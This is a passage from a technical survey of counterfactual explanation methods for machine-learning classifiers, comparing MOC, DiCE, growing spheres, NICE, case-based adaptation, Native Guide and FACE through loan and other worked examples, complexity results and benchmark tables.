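Both objectives require somebody to choose the weights before seeing any results. *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by keeping four quantities separate: how far the output is from the desired range, the Gower distance from the original, the number of changed features, and the distance to the nearest training case. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. The paper's method, MOC, returns the candidates that no other candidate dominates, and the user chooses among them.

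MOC finds counterfactuals with a genetic algorithm, which needs only queries to the model. It starts with a population of altered inputs. In each generation, it combines feature values from pairs of candidates, changes some values at random, and resets a few to their original values to limit the number of changes. It then discards any candidate that another matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one, and favours those that differ most from the rest. The benchmark used a population of 20 and ran for 175 generations.

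In one example, a 22-year-old woman had asked for a loan of 5,951 over 48 months, and the model gave her a 0.41 probability of being a good risk. MOC returned 136 candidates, but only 82 reached the required 0.5. The other 54 stayed in the results, despite a penalty for missing the target, because candidates that barely differ from the original application tend to be hard to dominate. The original itself can't be dominated, since it has a distance of zero and no changed features. Users have to filter out the invalid candidates afterwards. All 82 valid candidates shortened the loan, and 86% of them also reduced the amount, so she can learn more from the set than from any one of them.

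MOC also treats variety differently from DiCE. In the loan example, earning 7.5 thousand more is closer to the original than paying off one debt and earning 1.25 thousand more, and it changes one feature instead of two. MOC would drop the second option unless it was closer to a real case, whereas DiCE would reward it for being different from the first.

In a benchmark on ten data sets, for every valid counterfactual from DiCE, MOC found an alternative that dominated it on four criteria. The choice of criteria makes this result less decisive, since all four were MOC's own and DiCE's objective leaves out two of them, sparsity and closeness to training cases.

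*Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), which covers the points systems lenders use, also describes weights as hard to set, but rejects genetic search because of the computation it requires. One alternative it discusses is to rank the objectives, optimise the most important first, and let later ones worsen it only slightly. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) uses a similar ranking instead of dominance in a genetic search.

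### What "random perturbation" covers

Of these methods, which are often grouped together as random perturbation, only growing spheres really fits the name, because its samples depend on earlier results only through the radius. In gradient search, only the starting point is random, and the model's response determines every later step. Genetic search is in between, with random changes followed by selection. Dandl and colleagues compared MOC with a random search that had the same population size and number of generations. MOC was ahead in every generation, with the clearest gains on data with many features. Evidence that blind sampling works badly therefore doesn't necessarily count against directed methods.

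But a gradient search takes its direction from the model's output, regardless of whether anyone resembles the result. The 1.66 debts came from an exact calculation with no randomness. Like growing spheres, a gradient search uses no information about other real cases, apart from summaries such as each feature's range and typical spread. It can end among inputs unlike any in the training data, or at an adversarial example, where the model's output changes although people see no relevant difference.

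| Method | Access to the model | Use of other data | Returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's objective | gradients | spread and range of each feature | the best of several runs |
| Growing spheres | queries | none, apart from scaling | one counterfactual |
| DiCE | gradients | spread and range of each feature | a set of k |
| MOC | queries | ranges, nearest training case, relations between features | all undominated candidates |

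MOC is the exception. Its fourth objective refers to real cases, and one version of its random changes draws new values that fit the candidate's other features. (Another group of methods alters the input through a compressed representation learned from the data.)

### Locked features and allowed ranges

Users can prevent any of these programs from changing certain features. In a gradient search, one leaves the locked features out of the optimisation and clips the others to their allowed ranges. DiCE accepts a list of features it may change and limits on their values, such as a maximum income of 200,000. MOC resets locked features to their original values in every candidate and moves out-of-range values back to the nearest limit. For growing spheres, one could draw random values for the unlocked features only.

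Restrictions can push the closest counterfactual further away or leave none at all, but they never bring it closer. If the loan applicant can't earn more than 35 thousand and must pay off debts in full, her best option is to pay off one debt and earn 31.25 thousand. If her income can't change, she has to pay off both debts. If she can earn at most 31 thousand and pay off only one debt, her highest possible score is −0.02, so no counterfactual exists.

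The right restrictions also depend on what the explanation is for. One of DiCE's counterfactuals for the COMPAS data changed a defendant's race to Caucasian. This is useless as advice, but holding race fixed would have hidden it from an auditor. To get advice for a customer, Dandl and colleagues held age and length of employment fixed in an example with their software package. MOC then returned 53 candidates, and all 22 valid ones reduced the amount of the loan.

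Limiting each feature to the range found in the data can still allow impossible values. In Dandl and colleagues' diabetes example, one of MOC's counterfactuals lowers a woman's blood glucose from 120 to 3.29, which nobody could survive, and her number of pregnancies from 11 to 6.35. Requiring whole numbers would fix the pregnancy value, but a range check would not catch the glucose value. The data set records some missing glucose readings as 0, so 3.29 falls within the range.

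Separate limits for each feature also can't exclude impossible combinations. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual in which someone gains a higher degree and becomes younger, although each new value may be within its limits. They propose using known causal relations to filter out such results after the search, but this catches only violations of the relations that someone has specified.

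## Why a good counterfactual near the input is hard to find

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant and uses a program to search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Even if the program holds fixed the features she can't change and sets sensible limits on the rest, it can miss that change, or find it and still give her nothing she can use. Several obstacles cause this, and methods that remove one often leave the others in place.

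### Too many combinations to try

If an application has 20 features, each with 10 possible values, there are 20 × 9 = 180 ways to change one feature, 190 × 81 = 15,390 ways to change two, and 1,140 × 729 = 831,060 ways to change three. A computer can run a small model on all of these fairly quickly. But there are about 915 million ways to change five features, and even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels allows 80 million three-pixel changes.

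Some models allow a shortcut. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) consider models with yes/no features and ask whether changing at most k features can reverse the output. In a linear model, changing a feature moves the score by a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. A program can therefore rank the features by how far changing each one would move the score towards the other output, then change the top k. If that doesn't reverse the output, no other k changes will. Decision trees are easy too, because a program can work upwards from the leaves and record at each branch the fewest changes needed to reach the other output.

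Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks built from ReLU units, a standard type. So no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, which is to place guards at as few road junctions as possible so that every road has a guard at one or both ends. One can build a neural network that takes a yes/no feature for each junction, indicating whether it has a guard, and outputs "yes" only if every road has a guard. If the original input has no guards, the smallest counterfactual is the smallest set of guards needed for all the roads. A program that always found the smallest counterfactual quickly would therefore also solve the guard problem quickly. This difficulty arises even in networks with only a few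 layers.

This result is about the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, so finding the smallest change may be much easier in the networks that banks use. The result also concerns only the smallest change. Checking that a proposed set of changes works takes one run of the model, but it is hard to establish that no smaller set would have worked. Gradient and genetic searches don't guarantee the smallest set, so they can return more changes than necessary even when every counterfactual they return is valid.

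Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* that exact methods based on mixed-integer programming also have to solve an NP-complete problem, while the running time of nearest-neighbour searches grows only with the square of the number of features. But a nearest-neighbour search solves an easier problem, because it considers only real cases. Keane and Smyth found in 20 data sets that real cases on opposite sides of a boundary rarely differ in just one or two features. Asking the model for a counterfactual isn't reliable either, because language models can be wrong about where their own boundaries lie.

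### Changes that nobody can see

Even when the closest counterfactual is easy to compute, it may explain nothing. Suppose a linear model classifies images of 10,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1 and a weight of 0.01 on every pixel. One image scores 1 below the threshold. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the output changes. Nobody would notice the brightening, because 0.01 is less than three of the 256 shades of grey in an ordinary image file. Yet the new image is the closest valid counterfactual under Euclidean distance. If half the weights were −0.01 instead, the closest counterfactual would brighten half the pixels and darken the rest, perhaps in no pattern anyone could describe.

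An image altered in this way is an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues described as "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two coincide. They compared Wachter's objective with two well-known methods of attacking a model, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Suppose the score is linear near the input, with weights w, and falls short of the target by m. With suitable settings, all three methods then make the same change:

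x′ − x = (m / ‖w‖²) · w

Every feature changes in proportion to its weight. In the image example, m is 1 and ‖w‖² is 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, so each pixel changes by its weight, 0.01.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on data about adults' incomes and the COMPAS data, and measured how closely they agreed when they ranked the changes to the features. The rank correlations between counterfactual methods and attacks of the same type were between 0.90 and 1.00. These experiments used Euclidean distance and left every feature free to change, which is closer to how an attacker works than to how a bank would advise a customer.

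The counterfactuals for these tables may still have explained something, since a £5,000 rise in income is just as visible when an adversarial attack finds it. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and say the difference lies in whether the features mean something to people, as income does to an applicant and the brightness of one pixel does not.

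Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees. He points out that researchers also design attacks on tables, where every feature has a meaning, and that others have produced sensible counterfactuals for images. On his account, an adversarial example must be an input that the model gets wrong. Imagine an image classifier that never makes a mistake. One could still show that a certain 3 would have to turn into a 9 to get a different output, so counterfactuals exist for this classifier, but adversarial examples do not. (He adds a smaller difference: a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original, while an attack that works from slightly further away is still an attack.)

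This account helps explain why the same search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but explanations for tables. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different classes are far apart. An input very close to one image but classified differently is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's outputs are unreliable for such inputs. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, so models tend to generalize better to new cases.

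Freiesleben's criterion is harder to apply to a loan decision. One of his examples is an applicant who gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. The approval looks like a mistake because pets seem irrelevant to repayment. But if the model approves her at an income of £37,500, nobody knows whether she would have repaid, so nobody can say whether the approval is a mistake.

*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Schut, Costabello and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to avoid adversarial examples. The method trains several networks on the same data and looks for an input that they, on average, assign to the new class with high confidence. Separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, so a high average suggests that the input resembles the training data. The search is a modified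 adversarial attack that repeatedly picks the feature with the largest effect and changes it by a fixed amount. The resulting counterfactuals scored better than those of earlier methods on an automatic measure of interpretability, and training the networks on adversarial examples improved them further. Like DiCE, the method goes past the decision boundary, so its counterfactuals are somewhat farther from the original input.

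*Counterfactual Training* (2026) proposes training the model so that its counterfactuals are plausible. This could help a bank that is still building its model, but not an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

### Regions that no real case supports

A linear model has a single region for each of its two outputs, but a more flexible model can have several, and some may contain no real cases. If a search ends in one of these empty regions, the applicant learns how to get an approval that the data don't support. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) attributes unsatisfying counterfactuals to overfitting and to excessive generalisation, in which a model extends a pattern far beyond the data it was learned from.

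*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test for counterfactuals. A counterfactual passes if a continuous path connects it to a real case in the training data that the model classified correctly, and the model predicts the same class at every point on the path.

The researchers can't query a model at every point on a path, so they approximate the path with a chain of short steps. They draw a ball around the input, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified real case with the other output. They fill the ball with random points, run the model on each, and link points with the other output that lie close together. If a group of linked points includes the real case, the data support that group. For the remaining groups, they extend the search outwards in shells to see whether a chain leads to a more distant real case.

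They first measured how many inputs had unsupported counterfactuals in the ball around them. Then they took the riskiest inputs, where at least a quarter of the counterfactuals in the ball were unsupported, and checked what growing spheres and two other methods returned.

| Data and model | Inputs with unsupported counterfactuals nearby | Growing spheres' answers that passed, riskiest inputs only |
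| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 67% |
| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 84% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 93% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% |

Unsupported regions were common, but the searches usually returned answers outside them. On the recidivism data, only 6% of the answers for the riskiest inputs failed the test. LORE, a method that minimises the number of changed features, did better than growing spheres on all five rows, with pass rates from 70% to 100%. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods can produce answers better supported by the data if those answers are allowed to be farther from the input.

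They also report that logistic regression has no unsupported regions. Its boundary is flat, so everything on one side forms a single region, and one correctly classified case there supports all of it. A classifier that copies the output of the nearest training case has no unsupported regions either, because a straight line from any input to that case stays in the same class.

These examples also show that the test is easy to pass. If a logistic regression approves high earners, a counterfactual with an income of £10 million passes. So does the image with every pixel 0.01 brighter, as long as the training data contain one correctly classified image of the other class. Laugel and colleagues mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples pass too. The test is useful for detecting isolated pockets, but passing it doesn't establish that a counterfactual is plausible. Running it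 also requires the training data, which people outside the bank usually don't have.

### Criteria that pull apart

The closest counterfactual, the sparsest and the most plausible can all be different. Suppose that income and existing credit limit, both measured in standard deviations from the average, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The applicant is average on both, and the bank approves anyone whose two values add up to at least 2. She could reach the threshold by raising her income alone or by raising both.

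| | Raise income by 2 | Raise both by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features changed | 1 | 2 |
| Manhattan distance | 2 | 2 |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 1.41 |
| Relative frequency of such applicants | 1 | about 22,000 |

The last row comes from the formula for the normal distribution. The density at income a and limit b is proportional to exp(−(a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.38), which is e¹⁰ times as high at (1, 1) as at (2, 0). Changing only income is sparser, while changing both is more plausible and a smaller change in Euclidean distance. The two changes are equal in Manhattan distance. Sparsity and plausibility conflict here because income and credit limit normally rise together, so changing only one produces an unusual person.

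In other cases, no plausible counterfactual exists. If the bank approved only people whose income exceeded their credit limit by 2 of these units, about four applicants in a million would qualify. Every valid counterfactual would then describe someone very unusual, no matter how good the search was.

Manhattan distance encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it. Keane and Smyth cite tests in which many counterfactuals found with the MAD-scaled version still differed from the original in more than four features. Even a close, realistic counterfactual can be ambiguous. Schut and colleagues give the example of changing a handwritten 9 into a 4. The altered image may look like realistic handwriting, but readers could take it for either digit. Making it clearly a 4 usually means moving it further from the decision boundary, and therefore from the original 9.

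A short distance to a counterfactual may also reflect an unusual input rather than a good explanation. Stoica and colleagues use the distance to counterfactuals to detect images unlike those a network was trained on, because such images tend to lie closer to its decision boundaries. Given an unfamiliar image and a familiar one from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, their score correctly picked out the unfamiliar one about 97% of the time. They measured distance in one of the network's last layers and divided it by the distance from the average training image, so proximity to the boundary may not account for all of this result. But if something similar holds for loans, applicants with unusual circumstances would tend to get the closest counterfactuals, even though the model is least reliable for them.

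### Ties and sudden jumps

Under Manhattan distance, the two options in the table tie with every other way of dividing the increase of 2 between income and credit limit, so the applicant has infinitely many closest counterfactuals. In the image example, turning any 100 black pixels white also changes the output, at the same Manhattan distance as brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01. Freiesleben notes that the definition of a counterfactual allows such ties.

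Having many counterfactuals is less of a problem when they differ only in degree. If a program finds one for every $10 of extra salary, as in Keane and Smyth's example, it can keep the one with the smallest increase. Ties between counterfactuals that change different features are more serious, because which one the applicant sees may depend on the random starting point or the order of the columns in the data. Showing her several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, reduces this problem.

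Similar people can also get different counterfactuals. Suppose a model approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000 or savings of at least £20,000, and the distance measure treats a pound of income the same as a pound of savings. Two applicants have each saved £15,000, but one earns £35,100 and the other £34,900. The first needs £4,900 more income or £5,000 more savings, so her closest counterfactual changes her income. The second needs £5,100 more income or £5,000 more savings, so his closest counterfactual changes his savings. A £200 difference in income is enough to switch the explanation from income to savings, even though the search is exact and the model hasn't made a mistake.

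Another reason gradient-based searches are unstable is that two nearly identical inputs can lead to different local minima. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, show how a dishonest bank could exploit this. They trained models for which the counterfactuals of two groups, such as men and women, were on average about equally far from the original inputs. An auditor who compared these distances would conclude that the model treated both groups alike. But they also trained the models so that a small, fixed change to the favoured group's data would start the search near a much closer minimum.

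In one loan example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. Across data on loans and violent crime, and four search methods including Wachter's and DiCE, the hidden change made the favoured group's counterfactuals 2 to 20 times closer without making the model less accurate. These results show what a determined model owner can do, but they don't measure how often ordinary models behave this way. In the paper's small illustration with a normally trained model, the searches from both versions of the input reached the same minimum.

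Slack and colleagues found that the explanations became more stable when they added noise to the starting point, let the search use fewer features, or used a simpler model. An exact search would also avoid local minima, but for neural networks it would require solving the NP-complete problem, and it wouldn't prevent jumps like the one between income and savings.

### When the model changes

An applicant may take a year to follow the bank's advice, and by then the bank may have retrained its model. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested how many counterfactuals would still produce the desired outcome after the model changed. They trained neural networks on four data sets, generated counterfactuals with eight methods, and checked them against 200 altered versions of each network. Some versions had the same data but a different random start, while others had new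 data, some wrong labels, a different architecture or slightly shifted parameters.

| Method | Still valid, range over four data sets | Distance, wine data | Distance, breast-cancer data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wachter's objective | 52–68% | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| Nearest real case | 82–95% | 0.72 | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 97–99% | 0.53 | 1.86 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.30 | 2.62 |

The distances are MAD-scaled changes averaged over the features. The figures for Wachter's objective are low because its counterfactuals stop near the boundary, where even a slight shift in the boundary can change the prediction. If the boundary is as likely to move one way as the other, a point right next to it has about an even chance of staying on the correct side. On ordinary test cases, by contrast, retraining from a different random start changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions.

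The nearest real cases did much better, but they were also further away, which probably explains part of their advantage. Distance doesn't explain all of it. BetaRCE trains 32 additional models and searches for a counterfactual that is very likely to remain valid across models of that kind. On the wine data, its counterfactuals were both closer than the nearest real cases and more likely to remain valid. RobX moves a candidate towards a real case until the model's output is stable all around it, so its stability comes partly from real data. The benchmark covers only tables of numbers and doesn't measure sparsity or plausibility.

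Mathematical guarantees helped only against the changes they covered. The APΔS method guarantees with high probability that a counterfactual will remain valid under small random shifts in the network's parameters. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid under such shifts, but only 11% did after the network was retrained from a different random start.

This matters more when the counterfactual is meant as advice, because it then has to work for the model that will make the next decision. An explanation of a past decision has to be valid only for the model that made it. Still, if networks trained on the same data with different random starts would give different explanations, the applicant's explanation depends partly on chance, and she can't know that it does.

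*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists imperfect execution as a separate problem from changes in the model. If the bank tells an applicant that she needs an income of £37,500 and she reaches £37,400, it will still refuse her. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions one remedy, which is to compute a region of counterfactuals that remain valid under small changes. For example, the bank could tell her that any income of at least £37,500 with no more than two debts would be enough. She would then know that earning more than planned is safe, which a single target doesn't guarantee if it lies in an isolated pocket of approved inputs.

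## Finding and adapting real cases from the data

A bank can keep an applicant out of an isolated pocket of approved inputs by showing her a real application that its model approves. The simplest choice is the nearest unlike neighbour, which is the stored case with the smallest distance d from her among those that get a different output. The bank can run the model on all the stored cases once and reuse the outputs for every applicant.

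This search works with any model, and it always succeeds if at least one stored case gets the other output. It is also fast. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022), in *NICE*, measured an average of about 4 milliseconds per explanation for neural networks on 40 data sets.

The main attraction of using a real case is that it is plausible by construction, so the program needs no extra rule against 1.66 debts or a 19-year-old with thirty years of experience. This holds only if the records are accurate. The diabetes data use zeros for missing glucose readings, so a real case may include an impossible glucose level of zero.

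The disadvantage of a real case is that it can be farther from the original input than the best altered input is. It can never be closer, because a search over all possible inputs includes the real ones. The applicant with an income of 30 thousand and 2 debts could get her loan by earning 37.5 thousand, at a MAD-scaled distance of 0.75. If the closest approved customer earns 42 thousand and has 1 debt, the distance is 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, almost three times as large, and the explanation involves two changes instead of one.

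### How often a good one exists

To see whether this problem is common, Keane and Smyth took 20 public data sets often used for testing, paired cases from different classes, and counted the features in which each pair differed. In every data set, the share of pairs that differed in only one feature rounded to 0%. The share that differed in exactly two was 1.5% in the blood-alcohol data, 0.3% in both the iris flower and the voting data, and 0% after rounding in the other 17 data sets. In 15 of the 20 data sets, more than 99% of pairs differed in more than four features.

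Keane and Smyth conclude that good counterfactuals are rare, but their percentages are of pairs, and an applicant needs only one good partner. In the blood-alcohol data, which has 9,291 cases, 1.5% of the 19 million pairs is 285,000 pairs. If these were spread evenly, each case would belong to about 61 of them. A data set on abalone, a kind of shellfish, has 4,177 cases and 15.6 million pairs. It would take at most 4,177 good pairs to give every abalone a good partner, and that is 0.03% of the total, which rounds to 0%.

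Exact matching also makes good pairs look rarer than they are. Incomes of £30,000 and £30,010 count as different, so a data set with 60 continuous sonar readings per case will contain almost no matches, however similar its cases are. Keane and Smyth acknowledge this, but report that the share of good pairs typically stayed very low even when they treated values within 1% of each other as equal.

The share of cases that have at least one good counterfactual is much better evidence for Keane and Smyth's conclusion than the count of pairs. With a small tolerance for matching, this share was just over 20% for the abalone data and 4% for data on liver disease. It averaged about 11% over the five data sets they used in their next experiment, so natural counterfactuals alone would leave about nine in ten of those cases without a good explanation.

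### Reusing the differences from another pair

Their remedy comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones. Even if the applicant has no good partner in the data, somebody similar to her may have one, and the difference between that person and their partner suggests what to change in the applicant's case.

1. Store every pair of real cases that belong to different classes and differ in at most two features. Either member can serve as the case to be explained, so each pair counts twice.
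2. Retrieve the stored pair whose first member, the one with the applicant's outcome, is most similar to her.
3. Build a new case. It takes its values from the second member of the pair for the features in which the pair differs, and from the applicant for all the others.
4. Run the model on the new case. If the output has changed, the new case is a counterfactual.
5. If not, go through other real cases with the desired outcome, starting with the nearest, and copy their values for the same one or two features until the output changes or no cases remain.

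With the loan model from earlier, which approves scores of 0 or above and ignores housing, the procedure might go like this:

| | Income (thousands) | Debts | Housing | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicant | 30 | 2 | rents | −0.6 |
| Stored pair, refused member | 29 | 1 | rents | −0.18 |
| Stored pair, approved member | 36 | 1 | rents | 0.38 |
| First attempt | 36 | 2 | rents | −0.12 |
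| Another approved case | 41 | 1 | owns | 0.78 |
| Second attempt | 41 | 2 | rents | 0.28 |

The stored pair differs only in income, so the program changes only the applicant's income. The first attempt fails because she has one more debt than either case in the pair. The second succeeds with an income of 41 thousand, which is more than the 37.5 thousand she needs because the program can use only incomes that appear in the data.

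The result is an assembled counterfactual. It changes at most two features, but it lacks a natural counterfactual's guarantee of plausibility.

Keane and Smyth tested the procedure by holding back a tenth of each data set at a time and trying to explain those cases. They measured coverage, the share of cases for which they found a good counterfactual. Copying from the retrieved pair raised average coverage from about 11% to just over 40%, and step 5 raised it to just under 94%. For a data set of 6,400 wines, 559 stored cases were enough to raise coverage from 6% to almost 90%.

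They then compared how far the generated counterfactuals were from their original cases with how far good natural counterfactuals were from theirs. On average, the counterfactuals from the retrieved pair were about 1.2 times as far away, and 1.55 times in the liver data. Those from step 5 were about 1.1 times as far. When both steps succeeded and the program kept the closer result, the average ratio fell below 1 in all five data sets. These results are better than they sound, because the comparison distance comes only from the 11% of cases that had a good natural counterfactual, which were probably the easiest to explain.

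The experiment supports only the claim that reusing differences gives far more cases a two-feature counterfactual than the data alone do. Keane and Smyth did not test perturbation methods, which might have covered as many cases at shorter distances. They also did no user testing, but treated distance as a stand-in for usefulness and said that a proper test would need a series of user trials.

The follow-up by Smyth and Keane retrieves up to 100 stored pairs instead of one and tries the differences from each. Coverage rose above 80% on all ten data sets once the program used enough pairs. On average, coverage was almost double that of the 2020 method, and the closest counterfactuals were about three times closer than those copied from a single pair. The counterfactuals also used a wider range of features, over 80% of those in the abalone data but only 25% of those in a credit data set.

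Coverage could almost double, so the 2020 method must have covered far fewer than 94% of cases in these tests. One reason may be that the follow-up used a stricter test of validity. Another is that Smyth and Keane limited the number of stored pairs to at most twice the number of test cases. When Brughmans and colleagues programmed the 2020 method themselves and ran it on 40 data sets, it covered only 63% of cases for neural networks and 48% for random forests. Their data sets had only two classes, so the stricter test can't explain the shortfall there. The 94% figure seems to depend heavily on the choice of data.

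Smyth and Keane again left user tests and comparisons with perturbation methods for later work. They also chose not to measure how close their counterfactuals are to the data, arguing that such measures aren't relevant when every value comes from a real case. I don't find this convincing, because two ordinary values can make an impossible combination.

### NICE: moving towards the neighbour one feature at a time

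Brughmans and colleagues wanted a method that always finds a counterfactual. One of their examples is the Belgian customs service, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second. An officer who gets no explanation for a suspicious declaration may wrongly assume that the model was unsure about it.

NICE copies values one at a time into the case being explained from its nearest unlike neighbour that the model classifies correctly. At each step it tries every remaining feature in which the two cases differ and keeps the copy with the highest reward. At worst it copies them all and arrives at the neighbour itself, which is a valid counterfactual, so the search can't fail.

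The reward depends on what the user wants. Let g be how far a copy moves the model's score towards the other class.

- For sparsity, the reward is g, so the largest steps come first and the search tends to need few of them.
- For proximity, it is g divided by the distance that the copy adds.
- For plausibility, it is g multiplied by the fall in reconstruction error. This error comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the training data and restore them, and tends to restore unusual inputs badly.

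A fourth version does no copying and returns the neighbour. (The formula for plausibility has an odd consequence. If a copy moves the score the wrong way and also increases the error, the two negative numbers multiply to give a positive reward.)

In an example from data on adults' incomes, a 52-year-old divorced woman works 60 hours a week in sales, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. The versions of NICE differ in three features:

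| | Capital gains | Age | Hours per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $0 | 52 | 60 |
| Neighbour | $5,178 | 54 | 50 |
| NICE for sparsity or proximity | $5,178 | 52 | 60 |
| NICE for plausibility | $5,178 | 54 | 60 |

The sparse version shows that the capital gains are enough to change the prediction. It doesn't show how much of the $5,178 was necessary, because NICE either copies a value in full or leaves the original unchanged. The plausible version adds two years to her age, probably because people in these data with higher capital gains tend to be older.

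Choosing one feature at a time can also lead to unnecessary changes. Suppose a bank's system flags card payments that are foreign or made at a casino, and outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged". A payment at a foreign casino stays flagged if only the country or only the type of merchant changes, so every first step has a reward of zero. NICE breaks the tie by taking whichever feature comes first in the table. If this is the amount, and the neighbour's amount is different, NICE copies it and has no step for undoing the copy, so the explanation includes the amount even though it is irrelevant.

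Brughmans and colleagues compared the four versions with six other methods, on 40 data sets with a neural network and a random forest for each. They ranked the ten methods from 1 (best) to 10 for every explained case and averaged the ranks. These are some of the results for the neural networks:

| Method | Coverage | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
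| Neighbour only | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| NICE for sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE for proximity | 100% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE for plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| Keane and Smyth's method | 63% | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| DiCE | 70% | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |

In the first four rows, the real neighbours look most like the training data, which makes them the most plausible, but they are further from the original and differ from it in more features. Sparsity and proximity hardly conflict, and the versions of NICE that optimise them often give the same explanation.

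The last two rows are harder to interpret, because a method got the worst rank whenever it found no counterfactual. Keane and Smyth's method never changes more than two features, so its middling rank for sparsity must partly reflect the cases it failed to explain. Its poor rank for plausibility must also partly reflect those failures. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that DiCE's counterfactuals are less plausible than NICE's when both methods find one.

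The comparison by Dandl and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes only valid counterfactuals. It covers WhatIf, which returns real neighbours, and extended versions of NICE and the genetic method MOC. WhatIf's counterfactuals were the furthest from the original and changed the most features. MOC's were closer to the original and changed fewer features than NICE's, but NICE's were nearer to the training data. MOC did slightly better than NICE on a measure that combined the three criteria. Each group ranked its own method first, so their agreement about the trade-off is more informative than either ranking.

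NICE also becomes slow when there are many features. If the original and its neighbour differ in 100 features, the search may have to test 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 inputs, and Dandl and colleagues found that NICE then took about 17 times as long as MOC. Images have far more features, so Brughmans and colleagues suggest grouping pixels into meaningful regions, while Stoica and colleagues apply NICE to the values in one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels.

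### Native Guide: copying a stretch of a time series

Copying single values makes little sense for a heart recording or a day of temperature readings. If a program replaces one reading in a heart recording with the reading from the same moment in another patient's, it may produce a spike that no heart would make. Native Guide, which Eoin Delaney, Derek Greene and Mark Keane developed for time series, avoids this by copying a continuous stretch of readings.

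The method first retrieves the nearest unlike neighbour, which serves as the "guide". It then finds the section of the series that most influences the classifier's prediction and replaces it with the same section of the neighbour. If the predicted class stays the same, it replaces a longer section. As with NICE, the counterfactual becomes more like the neighbour at each step, but here a doctor can see which section of the recording would have had to look different.

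Brughmans and colleagues report that Native Guide did better than existing techniques for time series. However, the stretch copied from the neighbour's recording may not join smoothly with the original at its ends.

### FACE: a route through real cases

All these methods look for a good end state, but Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) argue in *FACE* that a person also needs a feasible way to reach it. Their example is a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary. Many people may earn that much, but he probably can't without first improving his skills.

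FACE treats the training cases as points on a map. It links any two that are no more than a chosen distance apart and gives each link a cost:

cost = −log p(midpoint) · distance

Here p is the estimated density of the data halfway between the two cases. Links through sparse regions count as longer, because the logarithm of a small density is a large negative number. The program then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to find the shortest route from the applicant to any real case that the model approves with enough confidence and that lies in a dense enough region.

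Suppose one route has a length of 4 and passes through a region with a density of 0.01, while another has a length of 6 and a density of 0.2. Multiplying each length by the negative natural logarithm of the density gives 4 × 4.61 = 18.4 for the first route and 6 × 1.61 = 9.7 for the second, so FACE chooses the longer one. A nearest-neighbour search would not account for the density between the start and end points.

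*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the exact cost of a link between two cases by adding up the contributions from every point along the line between them. Using only the midpoint approximates this cost, and works best when the links are short. A long link with its midpoint in a small cluster will get a low cost even if the rest of it crosses empty space.

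The user can also remove links. A bank would remove any that change an applicant's sex or make her younger, and she could ask the bank to remove any that involve a divorce. These restrictions apply to each step, so they can rule out a route even when its destination looks acceptable.

The evidence for FACE is thin. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested it on artificial data and on two handwritten zeros, each of which it linked to an eight through a series of real digits. On the artificial data, strict settings gave no counterfactual, looser settings gave a good one, and still looser settings gave a bad one. They didn't report how often the method succeeds on data about people, or whether anyone found the series of examples more helpful than the final counterfactual alone.

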